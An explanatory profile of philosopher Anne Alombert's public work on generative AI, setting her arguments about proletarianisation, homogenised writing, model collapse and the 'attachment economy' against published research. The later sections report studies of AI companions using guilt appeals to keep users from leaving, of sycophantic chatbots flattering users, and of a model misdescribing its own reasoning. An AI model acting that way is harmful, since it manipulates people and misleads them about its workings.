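# Anne Alombert's media interviews and public talks on AI and digital technology

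## Who Anne Alombert is and how her public audience grew after 2023

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher who writes and speaks about how digital technology affects thinking. She is a lecturer in contemporary French philosophy at Université Paris 8 and works in the tradition of Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who held that human beings think with and through their tools. Since 2023 she has regularly taken part in the French debate on generative AI, in newspapers and reviews, on radio, in public lectures and in state advisory bodies.

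She trained at the École normale supérieure de Lyon and wrote her doctoral thesis on Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon, two French philosophers whose work of the 1960s dealt with writing and with machines. An earlier version of her Université Paris 8 staff profile, *Anne Alombert*, also records four years of work with Stiegler. From 2016 to 2020 she helped design his research programme in Plaine Commune, a group of towns on the northern edge of Paris. Stiegler ran it through his association Ars Industrialis as "contributory research", in which residents of a place investigate its problems alongside academics. She now uses the word "contributory" in most of her proposals for digital platforms. In 2020, the year Stiegler died, she also co-wrote *Bifurquer*, a collective book under his direction.

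Her policy work began soon afterwards, with a seat from 2021 to 2025 on the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital questions. *Anne Alombert*, her current CV from Université Paris 8, lists among her work two of the council's reports, on digital technology and knowledge (May 2021) and on the attention economy (January 2022). It lists, too, a March 2024 note on recommendation algorithms, the programs that select which posts, videos or songs a platform shows each user. She also advises the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, as a member of its scientific and foresight committee.

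### Pharmakon and proletarianisation

Nearly all her public work draws on two of Stiegler's ideas, both of which go back to a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing and promises that it will improve memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their own memory and will seem wise without being so. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Derrida made this double meaning famous in a 1968 essay, and Stiegler extended it from writing to every technology.

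The claim goes further than saying that tools have good and bad uses, because the same property of writing does both the harm and the good. A text keeps words outside the head, so the reciter's trained memory decays, but readers can also go back over the words, compare them and dispute them. In her abstract for Université Paris 8's *Critique de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), a conference she co-organised, Alombert credits phonetic writing with making possible the argued debate on which both philosophy and democracy rest. The point came up again in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a published discussion with Henri Verdier and one other person, which notes that alphabetic writing was spreading when philosophy began.

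The most familiar reply to critics of new media is that people once said the same about writing and were wrong. Alombert can agree that writing turned out well, but she needs to explain to her audience why it did and whether the same conditions hold for chatbots. Writing presumably turned out well partly because societies taught people to read and write, which required schools and a great deal of time.

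The poisonous side is called proletarianisation. Marx described how the craftsman's skill passes into the factory machine, leaving the worker who tends it without the craft. Stiegler defined proletarianisation by this loss of knowledge rather than by low pay, so even a well-paid engineer can become a proletarian once a machine applies the engineer's knowledge in his or her place. He extended the idea from manual skills to the know-how of everyday life and finally to thinking, and he read Thamus's warning as the first description of the process.

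Alombert applies it to text generators. In the 2024 abstract she argues that statistical calculation is replacing individual acts of interpretation, and that this "new process of proletarianisation" could end in a general *bêtise artificielle*, or artificial stupidity. By this she means that people would lose mental capacities and shared meaning, not that the machines are stupid. She ends the abstract by asking whether a "positive pharmacology" is still possible, that is, whether anyone can still find the remedy in the situation. She uses medical vocabulary deliberately, and in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (Alombert, 2025) she calls for a "psycho-socio-pathology" of digital life.

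It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the claim that a technology is both remedy and poison, so *pharmakon* is more a way of posing questions than a finding. Proletarianisation is closer to an empirical claim. Someone who hands a task to a machine may still be able to do it, and researchers can test this by taking the machine away.

Alombert also gave a platform to an objection from her own side of politics. The announcement for the 2024 conference disclaims any wish to condemn particular devices, but one of the speakers, the political theorist Félix Tréguer of the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, argued for refusing the AI paradigm outright. In his abstract, he treats transparency, explainability and "frugal" models mainly as ways of getting the public to accept a deployment that its promoters present as inevitable. Anyone who shares that view will think that looking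 for the remedy concedes too much. The disagreement is about whether people can separate these technologies from the companies and bureaucracies that now run them. Stiegler's programme in Plaine Commune was based on the assumption that they can, which Alombert shares.

### "Digital schizophrenia"

Her first book for general readers, *Schizophrénie numérique*, was published in 2023 by Allia in Paris. Its subtitle translates as "the crisis of the mind in the age of new technologies". The title uses schizophrenia as a metaphor, not as a psychiatric diagnosis. The publisher's description of the English edition, *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays*, contrasts the celebration of "intelligent machines" by transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology, with the "psychological, social, and political costs" of digital technologies, which it says people are only beginning to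 grasp. The title could therefore be read as describing a culture split between excitement about minds in machines and neglect of the minds of the people using them, though this is an interpretation and not Alombert's own definition.

### The public record, 2022 to 2026

Alombert appeared in broadcasts before ChatGPT was released. Her CV lists two from February 2022, one on protecting attention from new technologies and one on reinventing social networks. The month before, the Conseil had published its report on the attention economy, the business model of holding users' attention to sell it to advertisers. Her policy work probably brought her those first invitations.

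OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In April 2023 Alombert published four articles with "ChatGPT" in the title. They appeared in the left-wing daily *L'Humanité*, on the political site Le Vent se lève, in the digital-culture magazine *Chut!* and on the Conseil's website. In June she wrote a second piece for *L'Humanité*, rejecting the term "artificial intelligence", and that summer she also wrote for the Belgian review *En Question* and for a blog hosted by the magazine *Alternatives économiques*. She had already written a chapter on the subject for a 2021 academic volume, titled "What should we call 'thinking' in the age of artificial intelligence?", but by 2023 editors of general publications wanted articles on it too.

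The table shows the radio and television appearances listed by Université Paris 8, with an exact date where the entry or the broadcaster's web address includes one.

| Date | Programme and outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | *L'école du futur*, SQOOL TV | Protecting attention |
| February 2022 | *Le meilleur des mondes*, France Culture | Reinventing social networks |
| April 2023 | *Le meilleur des mondes*, France Culture | The mind, from ChatGPT to TikTok |
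| May 2023 | *Dans quel monde on vit*, RTBF (Belgium) | Digital schizophrenia and "short circuits" |
| 28 May 2023 | *Idées*, RFI | Human and artificial intelligence |
| July 2023 | *Les rencontres de Pétrarque*, France Culture | Getting past the "war of intelligences" |
| September 2023 | *Le numérique pour tous*, Sud Radio | Work and human abilities |
| November 2023 | *Le meilleur des mondes*, France Culture | Choice in the digital age |
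| 4 April 2024 | *Le débat du jour*, RFI | Whether to ration the internet |
| June 2024 | *Parcours scientifique*, Fréquence Protestante | From an AI of imitation to one of contribution |
| 2 September 2024 | *Le téléphone sonne*, France Inter | Teaching the TikTok generation |
| September 2024 | *Tous connectés*, Fréquence Protestante | Digital schizophrenia |
| September 2024 | *Le grand JT de l'éducation*, SQOOL TV | The "digital pause" |
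| 19 December 2024 | *La tech la première*, France Inter | No subject listed |
| February 2025 | *Un peu d'air frais*, Radio Libertaire | New technologies and "programmed obedience" |
| 30 April 2025 | Afternoon news, Franceinfo | No subject listed |
| 13 July 2025 | *Idées*, RFI (listed under June) | Thinking with Bernard Stiegler |

The list also has four podcasts, two from 2023 and two from 2024. These entries give each programme's subject and approximate date, but not what Alombert argued. Only the entry for the RFI programme of 28 May 2023 names a fellow guest, Daniel Andler, a philosopher of cognitive science.

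Of Alombert's listed appearances on France Culture, the national station for ideas and the arts, only the July 2023 debate has any outside support, and that support is partial. France Culture's *Un été de Grandes Traversées* (2023), the station's press kit for that summer, announces five live public debates in Montpellier from 10 to 14 July, hosted by Caroline Broué. The second has nearly the same title as the entry in Alombert's list. The press kit names Andler as one of the week's speakers but doesn't mention Alombert, although it gives only a selection of names. The list has no entry for *Philosophie magazine*, where one might expect to find her.

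During 2024 she covered a wider range of subjects. In April she wrote on AI and democracy for the online daily AOC. The Paris 8 conference followed on 27 and 28 May, with speakers from philosophy, mathematics, physics, literature and the arts. In September she addressed children, screens and schools in an article on phones in classrooms for the civil servants' magazine *Acteurs publics*, an interview on the attention economy, and three of the broadcasts in the table.

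Alombert appeared more often in 2025, and more of her work ran in reviews with a general intellectual readership. In *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert (2025) asked whether people could produce AI collectively and so escape the hold of private firms. The website La Vie des idées published the article on 11 February, while heads of government were in Paris for an international AI summit. AOC published another of her articles in March, and the monthly *Esprit* published one on "algorithmic short circuits" in April. On 21 May she spoke at the Centre Pompidou's *L’IA aux frontières de l’esprit* (2025), a public discussion whose other guests included Jean-Louis Giavitto, a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. *Le Monde* published a piece by her on chatbots in June.

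Her second short book for Allia, *De la bêtise artificielle*, also came out in 2025, as did her introduction to Stiegler's thought. She gave lectures, including one in Lille that November, and presented her proposals for digital platforms in Montreal. *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025), a book of twenty contributions based on the 2024 conference, including one by Tréguer, appeared in December and was launched at a Paris bookshop in January 2026. *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud* (Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau, 2026), a long interview, appeared in a journal of political psychology in February. Giraud is the economist with whom she had written a book on capital and digital technology in 2024. A second long interview, the discussion in La Grande Conversation, followed on 2 June.

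### How much the audience grew

Her CV lists four press pieces for 2022, eight for 2023 and eight for 2024, counting only once an April 2023 article that appears twice. It lists three more for the first four months of 2025, where the press section stops. Her broadcasts rose from two in 2022 to six in each of the next two years, with three by mid-July 2025. The press pieces she wrote alone rose from one in 2022 to eight in 2023, a sharper increase than in the total, because she had co-written the other three from 2022.

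These figures are somewhat unreliable. Alombert compiles the list herself, and the version of her Université Paris 8 profile that stops in April 2024 has only six different press pieces and four broadcasts for 2023. She added two of each later, so part of any apparent growth may come from how carefully she kept the record in different years. More importantly, the list shows her output but not the size of her audience, since it has no sales, readership or listening figures. The outlets she appeared on are slightly better evidence of her audience. Half her broadcasts in 2023 were on France Culture. In 2024 none were, but she appeared twice on France Inter, which has the largest radio audience in the country. She also appeared twice that year on Fréquence Protestante, a small Paris station.

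The cause of the growth is also unclear. ChatGPT and *Schizophrénie numérique* reached the French public within about a year of each other, and the titles of the 2023 programmes give some evidence for each as the cause. France Culture centred its April broadcast on ChatGPT and TikTok, while the Belgian programme in May used the title of her book. Her seat on the Conseil, which predates both ChatGPT and the book, was a third source of invitations.

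Other people's writing gives some independent sign of her standing in France. Labourdette's *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences* surveys the French debate on generative AI and names her first, under the "pharmacological and political critique of technology". In *Au-delà des mythes de l'IA*, the arts magazine ArtsHebdoMédias gave the co-edited volume a notice. Her hosts' introductions have also changed. In May 2025 the Centre Pompidou billed her as the author of one book, *Schizophrénie numérique*. Verdier opened the 2026 discussion by listing four books and placing them in the "great French tradition" of the philosophy of science and technology.

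There is much less evidence of her audience abroad. Han's *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert* (2025) reviewed the English edition for the online journal *Alienocene* in April 2025, before the translation was on sale. Han was then a second-year doctoral student in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Now Online* (2025), the publisher, K. Verlag, welcomed the review and promised the translation for May 2025. It later took advance orders for shipping in September 2026.

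## Why she says generative AI is not intelligent

Alombert objects to the name "artificial intelligence" as well as to the products sold under it. She thinks the name makes people ask whether machines can think, when they should be asking what automated writing does to those who use it. She made this argument at length in a conversation with Henri Verdier, who became France's ambassador for digital affairs in 2018, and Philippe Lemoine, an entrepreneur and essayist who presides over the Forum d'Action Modernités. La Grande Conversation, the online review of the French think tank Terra Nova, published the conversation on 2 June 2026.

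Parts of Alombert's argument go back to 2023. In June of that year, she titled an article in *L'Humanité* "There is no artificial intelligence" and proposed the term "digital automata" instead, to break with "advertising ideologies". Also in 2023, in En Question's *La culture numérique comme alternative aux idéologies de la Silicon Valley*, she looked for the ideologies behind digital technologies and argued for democratising these technologies.

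### What is wrong with the name

She borrows the charge of advertising from Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher of science who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. Canguilhem complained in a 1980 lecture about expressions such as "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence", as Alombert recounts in her February 2025 article. He accepted the comparison as a research model for scientists, but said advertisers had made it a commonplace, which helped to hide decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. In 1958 Simondon had criticised the "mythical" robot, which people imagine as a double of man with a soul of its own, forgetting that human beings design, build and use it. Alombert sees the same myth in the March 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, which warned of digital minds. She accepts that the technology is dangerous but thinks such warnings put the danger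 in the wrong place.

Her point about rhetoric is fair. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 request for research funding, so it was promotional from the start. But a promotional term can still be accurate, and she needs an argument about intelligence itself to show that this one is wrong.

Alombert argues that human intelligence has never existed without tools. She told Verdier and Lemoine that it has "always already been artificial", from cut flints to ChatGPT. Stiegler called human memory "organological", meaning that it depends on both the brain and artificial organs such as books and screens. If that is right, anyone who pits human intelligence against artificial intelligence is comparing two things that do not exist separately. Alombert also suspects a political motive for describing people as systems that turn inputs into outputs,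 because this makes it easier to justify replacing them or to expect them to obey like computers.

Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), which announces a lecture for 17 November 2025 at the Lille philosophy festival, contains both parts of her position. It begins with the claim that artificial intelligence does not exist and ends by rejecting the opposition of humans and machines as separate entities. These parts are slightly in tension, because if all intelligence is artificial, the phrase "artificial intelligence" would seem to be redundant rather than false. Presumably she means that intelligence belongs to people with their tools, and never to the tool alone. That works well for a flint or a pen, but less well for AI agents, which people can give a goal and leave running for hours. She came close to this difficulty in 2026, when she described one AI writing a prompt for another,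 whose text then prompts a third, with no human interpretation in between, and said she could not quite find a name for it.

Lemoine also asked Alombert why her book's title mentioned only stupidity, when a *pharmakon* can be remedy or poison depending on the dose. She called the title a provocation, aimed at companies that offer chatbots as a cure for loneliness or teacher shortages. She said that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She said the stupidity in the title refers to "a collective loss of meaning", which she blamed partly on a flood of insipid text and images.

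The remark about the chair makes her thesis a claim about categories, which no test score could refute. But she also says that these systems cannot produce certain things, and evidence can count for or against that.

### Turing's game and Simondon's calculator

Lemoine cited Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. In Turing's opening version, a man gives written answers and tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part. Alombert concludes that the machine imitates someone who is already pretending, and that Turing was predicting that machines would deceive rather than think.

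Turing's paper supports her only in part. He later restates the game with a man in the woman's role, and many readers take this to mean that the machine only has to pass for a human being. He also called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which is close to her remark about the chair. But he expected that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction, a change in usage that her campaign over vocabulary resists.

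A modern version of the test gives her reading some support, because a model's success in it depended heavily on acting. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. The interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular sort of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

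Her main argument against judging by results comes from Simondon. A person and a pocket calculator can reach the same sum, she says, but they do not perform the same operation or even use the same number system. Knowing what a machine does therefore requires looking inside it.

Researchers at Anthropic have since done so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces, among other things, how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its output described carrying the one, as taught in school. Neither the correct answer nor the model's explanation revealed the actual operation, which strongly supports Simondon. The paper also reports that the model computed a rhyming word before generating the line leading up to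 it, which is hard to reconcile with Alombert's comparison of chatbots to a phone's autocomplete.

The fact that a machine works differently from a person does not show that it lacks intelligence. We still say that a person using an abacus is calculating. Alombert's conclusion needs the further premise that intelligence depends on how something works and not on what it achieves. In 1980, John Searle made a similar argument about understanding, using the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Labourdette thinks Searle's argument still has force against the claim that machines understand in the strong sense, but that it does not settle what happens in an actual conversation with a language model. The calculator argument seems strongest as a warning that equal results are poor evidence of equal processes, which leaves open whether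 the machine's own process should be called intelligent.

### Forecasting a word and forecasting a storm

Lemoine asked why language should be any different from the weather. Meteorologists do not claim to know every physical law behind a storm, he said, but if they forecast rain for two o'clock and it rains, people accept meteorology as a science. Alombert replied that storms existed before meteorology, just as people spoke before anyone modelled speech. She added that weather models predict storms without producing them, whereas language models make their predictions inside the machines people write with. When autocomplete suggests the end of a message and the sender accepts it, the prediction comes true because it was made. She calls this effect "performative".

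He was not satisfied. He said he expects thunder after great heat, just as he expects the word "thing" after "it's not the same", and asked what the difference was. She repeated her point about performative effects and added one about statistics. It is easy to predict that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, she said, but nobody can predict that one particular man, after a nightmare or because he can no longer stand his boss, will stay at home and perhaps change his life. She argued that software that always offers the most likely option pushes its users towards it, and that a culture then loses the exceptions through which it changes, such as a new style of painting, a new way of playing football or a new mathematical theorem.

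Her reply explains why predicting words has social effects that predicting storms does not. But Lemoine had also asked about knowledge, and she said little about whether a model that predicts language well has captured something true about language. The contrast with storms also weakens her argument, because "simulation" describes language models less well than it describes weather models. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a language model produces real sentences and programs that run.

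Experiments support her on the effect itself. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for pictures. Those who saw word suggestions wrote shorter captions, with fewer words that the system would not have predicted. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks on cultural subjects. The Indian participants wrote in a more American style when AI suggestions were switched on. The tasks in both studies were short, and they do not show whether people go on writing more uniformly once the suggestions stop.

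### Do chatbots always choose the likeliest words?

In February 2025, Alombert wrote that variety is lost because ChatGPT calculates the most probable sequence of signs from averages of past data, and so eliminates everything singular and new. This oversimplifies how current systems work.

The word "average" is misleading because a language model estimates how likely each next word is given all the text before it. Halfway through a proof, the likely continuation is the next step of that proof, not an average of everything on the internet, and an unusual request can make an unusual continuation likely.

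Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability, which engineers call sampling, so they don't always choose the most likely one. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A setting called temperature, T, raises each number to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the rarer words come up more often, and at T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Developers often exclude the least likely words before the draw, but even a program that picks the top word nine times in ten will write a 100-word passage made up entirely of top choices only about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9 to the power of 100).

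Randomness produces variety but not ideas, so reinforcement learning is a better answer to Alombert. Delahaye (2024), in *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, credited the leap in language models partly to better training methods, and reinforcement learning has become central. Developers let a model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make the successful ones more probable. An approach that hardly appears in the original texts can become the model's usual one if it works, so "most probable" no longer means "most common in the past".

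The same technique can also reduce variety when the scores come from human preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models tuned this way gave less varied outputs than models trained only on example answers.

The evidence supports her conclusion better than her explanation of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real, open-ended requests and studied responses from more than 70 language models. They asked 25 models to each write 50 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. They also had each model answer each of 100 requests repeatedly, and scored how similar its answers were in meaning. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases,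 on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

The researchers used random sampling throughout, but the answers were still similar. Such scores are crude, since two river metaphors can differ greatly in quality. But if models from rival companies give such similar answers, a user who switches chatbots for variety may not find much.

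### Slop and model collapse

Alombert expects mass-produced AI content to do damage in two ways, by burying better work and by becoming training data for later models. She told Verdier and Lemoine that she had worried about the first since 2022, and that "AI slop", the common name for such content when its quality is poor, had confirmed her worry. She mentioned music platforms and scientific journals. She also described a 2026 machine-learning conference, reported in *The Atlantic*, where AI had written many submissions and some researchers received reviews quoting sentences that were not in their papers.

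Deezer, the French music streaming company, reported in November 2025 that about 34% of the tracks it received each day were fully AI-generated. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged most of those plays fraudulent. So far, "drowning" describes the catalogue better than what people hear, partly because Deezer labels such tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. A platform that wanted to save on royalties could do the opposite, as Alombert fears.

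She also distinguishes disinformation from distrust. Disinformation deceives people who can still believe something. Once people assume any text or recording may be generated, she argues, they stop believing genuine ones too, and even liars can no longer deceive them. She compares this with Kant's argument that universal lying would make lying impossible. Verdier gave the example of the courts, where someone could dismiss any video as fake. This concern does not depend on machines being unoriginal, and better machines make the problem worse.

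Alombert cites a 2024 *Nature* paper on training models on generated text, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained a successor on that text, and repeated the cycle. Rare content disappeared first, and later the output stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The early loss of rare content is very close to what Alombert means by the elimination of singularities. She calls the effect "model autophagy disorder", a name from a separate 2023 paper by Alemohammad and colleagues, who mostly studied image generators.

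Later work has made the result look much less like a forecast. Shumailov and colleagues had already found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple mathematical model where the first generation has error c, replacement gives an error of n × c after n generations. With accumulation, the error never exceeds c × π²/6, about 1.64c, because each generation's new errors affect a smaller share of the total data. Experiments with text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

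Accumulation does not remove every problem. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a related mathematical setting, even one generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers, however, select their training data and deliberately add generated material that they have checked. So far, the self-poisoning that Alombert describes has not stopped models from improving, even as generated text has spread online.

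The economic part of her argument is that AI companies take from Wikipedia, newspapers and books without paying the people who would write future articles and books. Those people could stop writing even without model collapse. She agreed when Lemoine compared training data to soil that loses its fertility after too many harvests.

### The new theorem

Four months after the conversation appeared, an AI system produced a theorem of the kind she had listed among the singular acts by which a culture evolves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solutions are impractical to find, so programmers settle for approximations. The proof implies that for many of these problems,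 doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

This is a counterexample to the claim that algorithms working on probabilities eliminate every seed of novelty. It also weakens the view, which Alombert takes from Simondon and Stiegler, that only human beings can create the new and improbable. In La Grande Conversation, she said that generative AI is not really innovative because people could already write novels and recipes without it. This result undermines that remark because nobody had been able to prove the conjecture.

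She could reply that mathematics is a special case. A program can check whether a proof is correct, however strange it is, so a system can search through many improbable ideas and keep the one that works. No program can judge a new style of painting this way. That may be why models can find a new construction in complexity theory and still describe time as a river to almost everyone. If so, the proof refutes her general rule about novelty but does not weaken her worry about everyday writing. She could add that human beings posed the problem and wrote the mathematics the system learned from, which fits her view that intelligence always depends on what others have left behind.

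Simondon's point about the calculator still holds. The proof is correct whatever produced it, but that does not show that the system reached it as Moshkovitz would have. Canguilhem's warning also still applies, since OpenAI's staff decided what to release and when. But her proposed replacement for the name now has a problem, because an automaton, in the ordinary sense, is a device that repeats what its maker built into it, and nobody had built this construction into the machine.

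## What she says chatbots do to attention, relationships and learning

In public, Alombert talks mostly about the people who use digital services. She thinks social networks have weakened their users' attention, and that chatbots are starting to do similar damage to friendship and study.

### From the attention economy to the attachment economy

In the attention economy, social networks make more money the longer users stay. Their recommendation algorithms compare each user's viewing history with those of millions of others, predict what will keep that person watching, and show it next. In her July 2025 article, Alombert describes design features that also help hold users' attention. Infinite scroll, invented by the designer Aza Raskin, removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Notifications bring people back after they leave. Public counts of likes and followers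 make users compete for recognition, and almost all of them lose.

Alombert borrows the American media theorist Katherine Hayles's distinction between the deep attention that suits a book and a "hyper attention" spread over many tasks at once. She fears that people who spend all day in hyper attention lose the ability to concentrate on anything, though she does not think it is harmful in itself. *Panser les écrans et les esprits* (Alombert, 2024), the text of a 2023 seminar talk, treats this as a question of the "ecology of attention". Its title puns on *penser*, to think, and *panser*, to dress a wound.

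A 2025 trial by Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues, *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, gives her some support. They asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving calls and texts, and participants' sustained attention improved on a computer test. But only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The block also cut off maps and email along with the feeds, so the trial cannot show that recommendation algorithms were to blame. Alombert is also careless with one of her numbers, writing that 89% of YouTube videos have no views. McGrady (2024), in *What We Discovered on 'Deep YouTube'*, found that about 4% had no views and 89% had no likes.

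Alombert told Verdier and Lemoine in La Grande Conversation that chatbots continue the business of feeds in a different way. A feed predicts what a user will want to watch, a chatbot predicts which words will answer a request, and both tend to confirm what the person already thinks. Feeds capture attention, but chatbots also capture affection, so she speaks of an "attachment economy". Her usual example is Replika, a San Francisco company that sells virtual companions as a cure for loneliness.

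The charge looks accurate for companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes that users typed into six popular apps. In roughly four cases in ten, the app replied with something designed to delay the user, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint of news they would miss. In follow-up experiments, these replies kept people chatting longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance. One of the six apps, built for mental wellness, sent no such replies, which fits Alombert's view that the business model is the problem.

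The charge less clearly applies to general chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. They report 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share is still nearly 50 million. The financial incentive also differs, because another minute of scrolling brings in advertising revenue, whereas another minute of chat adds to the company's computing bill without changing what a subscriber pays. This difference is shrinking, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

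### A machine that says "I"

Verdier remarked that these systems nearly always simulate emotion ("you're so right", "I'm sorry"), and that it is hard to think about them without saying that they want or believe things. Alombert agreed and mainly blamed their use of the pronoun "I". Speakers use "I" to refer to themselves, so the word implies someone capable of self-reference. A chatbot may say that it is not human, but "from the moment it says 'I', it's too late". She would like companies to stop having chatbots use the pronoun.

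Alombert knows that the tendency to attribute human qualities to machines is old. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it even though they knew it was a program. She objects that companies now deliberately exploit what Weizenbaum discovered by accident. In her February 2025 essay, she extends the point to everyday terms such as "smart" phones and "conversational agents", which credit devices with mental abilities. The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie make a similar case in English. *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that they want writers to describe what a system does and to credit actions to the people using it.

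*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the pronoun matters. In the study, 2,165 Americans read answers from a mock chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system", and some also heard the answers spoken. Hearing the voice made people treat the system as more human and trust it more. Using "I" raised trust on only one of the topics tested. A company could therefore obey a rule against "I" and lose very little of the effect, provided it kept the warm voice.

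In a larger experiment, reported in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Davidson, Saunders and colleagues varied a model's warmth by altering its internal workings so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The trials involved 3,532 participants, and some lasted a month. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment to them, and came to see them as more like a friend than a tool. A month of heavy use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. These findings are close to what Alombert means by attachment, and are better evidence for it than anything she cites.

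### Friction, and Winnicott's blanket

Alombert thinks it is good for us that other people disagree, are busy and sometimes don't want to listen, since dealing with them takes patience and tact, and changes us. Talking to an assistant that is always available and requires nothing in return exercises none of those skills. She expects people who rely on one to lose them, which is a social form of proletarianisation. She compares such users to Narcissus, who fell in love with his reflection because he took it for someone else.

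Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues tested part of this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The eleven models they examined endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than human respondents did. In one experiment, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains its model on user ratings has a reason to leave the flattery in. But developers can turn flattery down, as the comparison version in the experiment shows, so "mirror" describes some chatbots but not all of them.

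Alombert's argument about virtual companions draws on the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. At first, a baby does not distinguish itself from its mother. When she goes away, a blanket or soft toy (in French, a *doudou*) helps the child bear her absence. The child treats this object as neither quite part of itself nor quite part of the outside world, and Winnicott called it a transitional object because it leads from one to the other. Once the child has some distance from its mother, the two can have a relationship. Alombert calls virtual companions "anti-transitional objects" because they lead users back to a state where nothing resists their wishes. She notes that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had first made a chatbot modelled on a friend who had died, and interprets this as a refusal to mourn.

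Alombert's comparison of chatbots with Winnicott's transitional objects is weaker than it looks. Like a chatbot, a child's blanket offers no resistance. It is always there and never argues, and Winnicott thought the child should be free to love it and maul it. It is transitional because the child eventually loses interest and nobody tries to prevent this. A widower who rehearsed a difficult telephone call with a chatbot and then made the call would be using it much as Winnicott describes. Alombert's argument therefore depends on the business model of chatbots, which send notifications to bring users back.

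Verdier said he had overheard his twenty-year-old daughter call a man a real bastard for using ChatGPT to write his break-up letter. He wondered whether young people were developing their own ethics.

COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the CNRS, thought public researchers should pay more attention to social robots, including chatbots, and to the effects of becoming attached to them. The best-known trial since then is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Those who chatted longest were lonelier and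 more dependent on the chatbot.

That last result is the one critics quote, but it is the weakest because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how participants would have changed over the month without one. Alombert would predict the drop in socialising, though it was small.

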